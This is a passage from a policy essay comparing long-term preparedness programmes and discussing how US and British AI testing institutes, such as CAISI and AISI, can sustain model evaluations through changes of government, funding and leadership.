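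Later research gives politicians less excuse for neglecting preparedness. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises 2022 work by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor that found more public support for preparedness than legislators typically expect. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a study in which opposition came from missing or mistaken information, not from a lack of personal experience with disasters.

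These findings are compatible with the earlier one, because people may sincerely support preparation when asked and still not let it affect their vote for president. For example, six in ten Americans told the Pew Research Center that monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, yet the telescope was underfunded for years. Explaining preparation better might help, but supporters would still have to make it affect how people vote or find funding that doesn't depend on elections.

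### The causes compared

The table shows how far six common causes of failure apply to each programme. Some entries are matters of judgement.

| Cause | British pandemic planning | US nuclear waste | Asteroid survey | Montreal Protocol | Nuclear-test monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate without money | Partly: planners moved to other work | No: over $50 billion is in the fund, but Congress controls it | Yes: no money for a telescope | No: a fund helps poorer countries | No: members contribute every year |
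| No owner | Partly: too many bodies shared the work | No: the Energy Department is responsible, but does not pay the damages | Partly: an office since 2016, with too few staff | No | No: a permanent commission |
| One assumed scenario | Yes: influenza | Yes: one site | No | No: regular reassessment | No: several ways to detect a test |
| Local veto | No | Yes, in practice | No | No | Partly: nine countries block the treaty but not the network |
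| No trigger | Yes: stalled work had no consequence | Partly: missing the date led to damages, but not to a new site | Partly: warnings have a trigger; missing the deadline led only to annual reports | No: assessments at least every four years | Partly: detections reach governments, but inspections must wait |
| Fading attention | Yes: after Cygnus | Yes: after 2010 | Partly: popular but low on NASA's list | No | No: daily operation continues |

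Money alone was clearly not enough, since the nuclear waste programme had more than any other programme here. Deadlines weren't enough either. Both American programmes missed theirs, and the people with the power to correct the problem faced few consequences. The asteroid law at least produced a roughly annual figure showing how far behind NASA was. Britain had nothing similar for Cygnus, so the work could stall without anyone outside government noticing.

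The two better programmes kept their technical work going while politicians disagreed. The ozone panels had a date for the next assessment whether or not anyone wanted stricter rules, much as the Thames Estuary plan is reviewed every five years. The test-ban commission could build stations even though its treaty was not in force. By contrast, the American biosurveillance centre was backed by a law but relied on its partners to share data voluntarily.

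### How much five cases can prove

These programmes are well known partly because of how they turned out, so the apparent causes of their delay or failure are unreliable. Suppose 80 of 100 long-term programmes lack secure funding, and half fail whether or not they have it. Then 40 of the 50 failures lack secure funding, and someone who studied only those failures would blame the lack of funding even though it made no difference. Comparing them with the successes would reveal the mistake, because 40 of the 50 successes also lack secure funding.

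Adding two successful programmes is therefore useful, but not enough to separate six causes. These two also differ from the others in ways the table leaves out. Both are international, both watch for something that instruments can detect in the air or the ground, and both began with a fairly clear idea of the danger. Hindsight also biases official reviewers, who read the old memos knowing what happened. Vallance's letter looks prophetic now, but governments receive many sensible warnings about dangers that don't materialise.

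NASA's two targets for finding asteroids make a fairly strong comparison because the same agency pursued both under similar laws. It reached the first, for the largest asteroids, only a couple of years late, but it was just halfway to the second, for smaller ones, more than four years after the second deadline. This counts against general incompetence as an explanation. It doesn't prove that lack of money was the only cause, because the second task was much harder as well as underfunded. Smaller asteroids are far more numerous and harder to see.

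In 1999 the Energy Department opened a deep repository for military nuclear waste near Carlsbad, New Mexico, where many local leaders had wanted it. The waste is of a different kind from that planned for Yucca Mountain, and state politicians fought over the terms, but the department could evidently build a repository. Local opposition is therefore a more convincing explanation for Yucca Mountain's failure than it would be if Yucca Mountain were the only case.

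The influenza assumption is also a convincing explanation because the records show how it led officials to leave quarantine and lockdown out of their plans, so the argument doesn't depend on counting programmes. It's less certain how many lives a better plan would have saved. The international index that ranked Britain second put the United States first, and both countries had high death tolls, so preparation on paper evidently had limited influence on deaths.

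### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Delay does more harm in AI monitoring than in asteroid tracking. NASA has found 45% of its target asteroids, and those records will remain useful while it looks for the rest. A half-finished set of AI tests loses most of its value within a year or two as new models arrive. Even the pace of the better programmes would therefore be too slow for AI. The ozone layer changes slowly enough to be assessed every four years, but AI would change far too much in that time.

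One advantage of AI's speed is that officials can check a forecast each time a new frontier model appears, and can learn within months if a warning was late or a test missed something. Asteroid planners may wait centuries for the event that tests their work. Frequent news about AI may also keep politicians interested, but it could just as easily draw them from one incident to the next and away from slower changes.

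Private companies build frontier AI, and they can influence both the rules and the measurements. Asteroid monitoring does not have this problem, because an asteroid cannot influence either. Ozone protection is a closer comparison, because private firms made CFCs and at first resisted controls. But those firms could sell substitutes, and the largest producer, DuPont, came to support international limits before the treaty was complete. An AI developer has less reason to accept a limit, because the product that worries the government is usually the one the developer most wants to sell.

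The nuclear network's independence is also hard to copy. Its stations can detect an explosion without help from the country that caused it. Satellite images and electricity readings let AI monitors observe large data centres with similar independence, but no outside instrument can show what a model inside one has learned to do. Officials need access to find that out, which requires the developer's cooperation or a law. Monitors can still build the technical side first, as the test-ban commission did, for testing public models and counting chips, but this won't reveal much about models that companies keep private.

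## Keeping a monitoring programme going across changes of government

A ten-year American test series will span at least two presidential elections. Each new administration can change who runs the tests, what the tests measure and whether anyone outside government sees the results. The American testing centre has been through most of these changes in three years, many of them under one president.

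### Three names in three years

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up in late 2023, under President Biden, without an act of Congress. The institute belonged to the standards agency NIST, and leading developers volunteered to share details of their models with it. Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave it its current name in 2025. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as a shift of emphasis away from safety.

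In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director. The White House removed him four days later, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Washington Post report that officials acted after realising he had worked at Anthropic. The company and the administration were in a dispute at the time. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term, succeeded Burns.

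At about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CNA reported this in October, citing The Information.

In May the centre announced that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, then took the announcement down. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which relies on unnamed sources, attributes the removal to White House officials who were still finishing an executive order on frontier models. Trump signed the order on 2 June. Cairncross and others then told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government put the order into effect, but testing continued.

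The centre had published assessments of Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. But the centre had revealed little about its methods, so outsiders could not have continued the assessments.

Later in June the government blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for nearly three weeks. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested Mythos days beforehand and that Fall had been briefed on what it could do, but that the findings had little effect on the decision. In July the White House left the centre out of Gold Eagle, a new scheme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities. Fall resigned that month without a public explanation, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head.

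After the September order on "super intelligence", CAISI was given its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's main page on AI, now also has the new term in its title. The change makes little difference to the tests, but archivists will need to link the old and new terms for anyone to find both halves of the record in 2036.

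In October, CNA reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. On 8 November, when CAISSI still had no permanent director, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* cited two former officials who said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

On 3 December, administration officials met the companies that had signed Trump's voluntary safety accord. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to aim for board reviews of their compliance by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. None of the milestones in that account includes a task for CAISSI.

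### Lost independence or more influence?

Critics told AP that politicians might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others expect a testing office close to the president to gain prominence and perhaps funding.

The second view is more plausible than it may sound. CAISI had some of the best technical staff in Washington, but nobody in government or at the companies had to act on their findings. An independent laboratory offers little protection if its results reach decision-makers too late or not at all. A White House official told The Information that the centre's leaders were moved because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

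Both readings can be true, because one is about what the public learns and the other is about what the president hears. The public has clearly lost information, since the reports stopped. They stopped months before AP described the new reporting arrangement, so that arrangement can't be the original cause, but Cairncross was involved in both. The gain in influence is still only a prediction, and a decision about a model that visibly followed CAISI's findings would be a good test of it.

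Even if the gain is real, it may not last. It depends on a few officials who will leave by January 2029, and their successors may have no interest in an office they associate with the previous president.

### Britain's institute

Britain's AI Safety Institute has already survived a change of government. The Conservatives set it up in 2023, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus to crime and national security. It kept testing models for dangerous skills, without a break in the series.

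AISI has no firmer legal basis than CAISI, and ministers could close it without a vote in Parliament. In late 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised to put AISI on a statutory footing. The government had not delivered its promised legislation on frontier AI by July 2025 (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025), and Britain still has no such law.

The main differences are money and standing. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI, according to AP. Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. These ratios imply AISI budgets of roughly $80 million and $60 million, so the two estimates probably cover different things, but the gap is large in both.

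By a rough calculation, timing people on one set of long test tasks could use up most of $10 million. Suppose a centre wants 300 tasks that each take a skilled person 100 hours, and pays three people $100 an hour to do each one. That costs 300 × 100 × 3 × $100, or $9 million, not including the cost of testing any models.

AISI is also better connected. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre draw on its work. According to Transformer, the developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list vulnerabilities that AISI found but none from CAISI. This is suggestive, though CAISI may have passed on findings that nobody published.

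Both institutes test unreleased models only by agreement with the developers. If a future British government lost interest in AISI, its budget and connections could disappear as quickly as the American centre's publications did.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

A law doesn't guarantee that a programme will survive either. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) by statute in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw OTA and appointed its director for a six-year term. OTA produced roughly 750 studies on subjects from nuclear war to medical technology. It usually set out options and their consequences and left the choice to Congress.

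Republicans won both chambers in 1994 after promising to shrink government, and wanted to start with Congress's own budget. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cost about $22 million a year and had few defenders among voters. Its studies often took 18 months or more, which was too slow for many bills, and critics thought other congressional agencies could do the work. Some conservatives also considered it biased. In 1984 it had angered supporters of President Reagan's missile defence programme by concluding in a paper that a near-perfect defence was too unlikely to base policy on.

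Congress gave the Office of Technology Assessment no money for fiscal year 1996, and the office closed in September 1995. The statute that created it is still in force, so Congress could reopen the office by funding it. In 2019 the House approved $6 million to do so, but the final budget did not include the money.

OTA's reports survive in public archives, including one at Princeton University, but Congress lost the staff who knew how to run such studies and could explain them to a committee. The Congressional Research Service continued to answer members' questions, and the National Academies could still write long reports under contract. GAO, the congressional auditor, has since rebuilt part of what OTA did. It began a small technology assessment programme in 2002 and gave the work its own division in 2019, about a quarter of a century after Congress closed OTA.

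The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had a statute, a bipartisan board and a fixed-term director, but Congress voted on its funding every year and closed it by withdrawing that funding.

### Statute and money

A monitoring duty set by statute is harder to end than one set by executive order, because repealing it takes a public majority vote. Trump ended the reporting duty in Biden's 2023 order with a signature. However, ministers can still easily change any details the law leaves to them. Canada's law required a census but let the cabinet choose the questions, and in 2010 the cabinet replaced the compulsory long questionnaire with a voluntary survey. The response rate fell from about 94% to under 70%, and the statistics office had to withhold results for about a quarter of communities. The next government restored the compulsory form for 2016, but nobody could recover the missing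 answers for 2011.

Congress is considering a bill, the American AI Security Act, that would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to certain models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model and could take another 30. The law would protect the testing but not necessarily CAISI, and an intelligence agency is less likely than a civilian one to publish results. The bill generally lets a developer release its model if the government misses the deadline, so a president who disliked the law could weaken it by leaving the testers short of staff.

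Passing any such law will be difficult. Brugger reports in *Classified briefing set to include embattled Commerce official is postponed* that talks on AI safety legislation collapsed before the midterm elections. Lau and colleagues put the Democratic majority at 56–44 in the new Senate and at least 259–173 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a new law will need Republican support. Getting that support will take time, but a law that both parties helped to write is also less likely to be repealed after the next election.

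Multi-year funding protects a programme from the kind of yearly vote that closed the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It also lets managers sign long contracts and hire people who would not leave a secure job for a one-year post. In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for Project BioShield, which buys medicines against biological and other attacks. Manufacturers could then expect a buyer for products that took years to develop. But Congress later moved some of the money to other programmes, which it could do because no Congress can bind the next one. Funding set years ahead can also fall short if the cost of testing AI rises much faster than planned.

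### Directors and staff

A fixed term is meant to let a director publish bad news without losing the job. GAO's head serves a 15-year term, which can span several presidencies, and only Congress can remove him or her. A fixed term gives much less protection when the president can end it early. The commissioner of labor statistics has a four-year term, but the law allows earlier removal, and in August 2025 President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, hours after a poor jobs report.

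Courts might strike down a law that gave CAISI's director stronger protection from dismissal. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president must be able to dismiss the single head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. That ruling may not apply to a centre that only tests and reports, because such a centre has far less power than the bureau. A body that answers to Congress, as GAO does, is safer. Stronger protection would also make a poor director as hard to remove as a good one.

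Retaining technical staff does more to preserve knowledge than a director's term does. Written records never cover everything, so someone has to remember why a task was dropped in 2027 or how an old scaffold worked. If a quarter of a testing centre's staff leave each year, about 32% of the original team (0.75^4) remains after four years. If a tenth leave each year, about 66% remains.

A government can keep such people, as NIST has done in its physics laboratories. William Phillips joined in 1978 and was still there when he won a Nobel Prize in 1997. Keeping AI researchers is harder, because companies pay far more and researchers outside them may fall behind. AISI pays its technical staff above ordinary civil service rates. A government could also let people move between companies and the testing centre, with rules against working on a former employer's models. Burns's removal will discourage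 such moves in the United States, where many of the people who best understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them.

### Publication, Congress and outside copies

By law, the administrator of the US Energy Information Administration doesn't need other officials' approval for the substance of a statistical report. CAISI's director had no comparable protection, so Cairncross could stop CAISI's reports without changing a law.

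A right to publish works best when combined with a duty to publish by a set date. A 1990 law requires the US federal government to assess the effects of climate change at least every four years. The first assessment came out in 2000. The second was overdue when environmental groups sued, and it came out in 2009 after a judge ordered the government to produce it. A deadline that outsiders can enforce in court is worth having even if the government ignores it at first. But a court can more easily make the government publish a report than ensure that the report is good. In 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the people writing the sixth assessment and took down the website that held the earlier ones.

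General transparency laws are a weak substitute. After a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, the administration reached an agreement in September with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project about records on its AI testing framework. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Even a successful request produces records only after the event, and only those somebody thought to ask for.

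Security officials reasonably object to publishing everything, because a full account of how a model broke into a power company's network could help an attacker. The centre could instead publish scores, uncertainty intervals and the test version, and send the details to Congress in secret. Five Democratic senators asked for a similar arrangement in August when they questioned the administration about its restrictions on AI models. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that they wanted an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary.

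Reports to the legislature put a programme's work in front of the people who control its budget. They also set a deadline, so people can notice when a report is missing. They fail when nobody reads them, and they can lapse by accident. A 1995 law ended many regular reports to the US Congress at the end of 1999 unless Congress chose to renew them. An annual AI report would be safer if a named committee had to hold a hearing on it, but committees compete over jurisdiction. Lau and colleagues, citing Semafor, report that some incoming chairs were lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own committees' jurisdictions.

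Copies outside government protect the past record. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention took down health data in January 2025, university and volunteer archives had already saved much of it, and a judge soon ordered the agency to restore pages. For AI, a university could hold the public scores, while GAO or a foreign partner such as AISI could hold the confidential test files. Developers would have to agree to this when they first grant access. However, copies preserve only existing data, and scores are of little use for continuing the series without the test's code and settings.

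### Rules with a scheduled review

These protections make a programme harder to change, and an AI programme has to change often. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) studies a way to build change into a rule. It defines planned adaptation as an advance commitment to re-examine a policy, together with a systematic effort to produce the facts the review will need. Without that research, a review tends to repeat the old argument with the old evidence, and the research may never affect the rule if no review is planned.

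"Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation" looked for American environmental, health and safety programmes that both revise their rules as evidence changes and arrange for new evidence to be gathered. It found only a handful, although calls to review regulations were common. One of its main examples is the limit on fine particles in the air, which come from engines, power stations and fires. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air quality standards every five years, with advice from independent scientists. When the agency first limited fine particles in 1997, the evidence was disputed. Congress then funded research, and a committee of outside scientists set its priorities so that the next review would have better evidence. The agency has since lowered the limit on the annual average from 15 micrograms per cubic metre to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024.

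The schedule slipped even here. The agency completed reviews of its particle standards in 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012, 2020 and 2024. Four of the five gaps were longer than five years, and the agency completed the 1997 review only after a health charity sued. Still, the reviews continued under presidents of both parties, which most voluntary programmes have not done.

Unsurprisingly, few programmes work this way. Officials have to pay for research that may prove their own rule wrong. Companies dislike investing to meet a standard that may soon change. Politicians gain little from supporting the research or changing the standard, since voters seldom reward preparation.

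A law could require CAISI to review its AI tests every six months and to start building replacements before models solve the existing ones. The law should also fund a period in which the centre runs the old and new tests side by side.

A monitoring programme's rules should not expire when they are due for review. An American law that protected companies when they shared information about cyber threats lapsed on 30 September 2025 because Congress had not renewed it in time, despite wide support. Congress revived it about six weeks later, but only temporarily. If a testing programme needs a vote to continue, its opponents can stop it by delaying the vote. If the old rules stay in force until somebody replaces them, a delay leaves an outdated test in place, which is bad but easier to fix than a period with no testing.

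### When protection goes too far

A protected measure can stay in use for decades after it stops being useful. The official American poverty line goes back to the early 1960s, when Mollie Orshansky, an economist at the Social Security Administration, multiplied the cost of a basic diet by three because families spent about a third of their income on food. The government has since adjusted the line for prices but kept the basic method, although families now spend a much smaller share of their budgets on food. Many benefits depend on the line, so changing it would leave some people worse off.

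An AI threshold written into law could be hard to replace. If Congress set 10^26 operations as the threshold for a frontier model, companies would design around it and officials would base their reports on it, so both would have reasons to resist a better definition. The Census Bureau has partly solved this problem for poverty statistics. Since 2011 it has published a second poverty measure alongside the official one, which preserves the old series without implying that it is still the best measure.

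The democratic objection is harder to answer. Voters may elect a government that considers AI risk exaggerated and would rather spend the money on hospitals. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice in November 2026. If voters care this much, it would be odd to prevent them from changing AI policy. Protecting a monitoring body can also serve the interests of the companies it tests. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's power, perhaps because it values competent testing, or because it prefers a friendly voluntary tester to a strict regulator.

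This objection is strong against protecting decisions but much weaker against protecting the figures. An elected government should be free to cut the budget, ignore a warning or abolish the centre. But voters can judge those choices only if they can see the evidence, so a government that can quietly stop the reports can avoid being judged. Even a president who was right that the risk was exaggerated would have trouble proving it without the reports.

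Canada adopted a sensible compromise after its census dispute. Since 2017 its chief statistician has had control over methods and can be dismissed during a fixed term only for cause. The cabinet can overrule the chief statistician's choice of methods only through a formal order that it must put before Parliament. A similar law for CAISSI would have let the White House stop the reports in June 2026, but only if it publicly told Congress.
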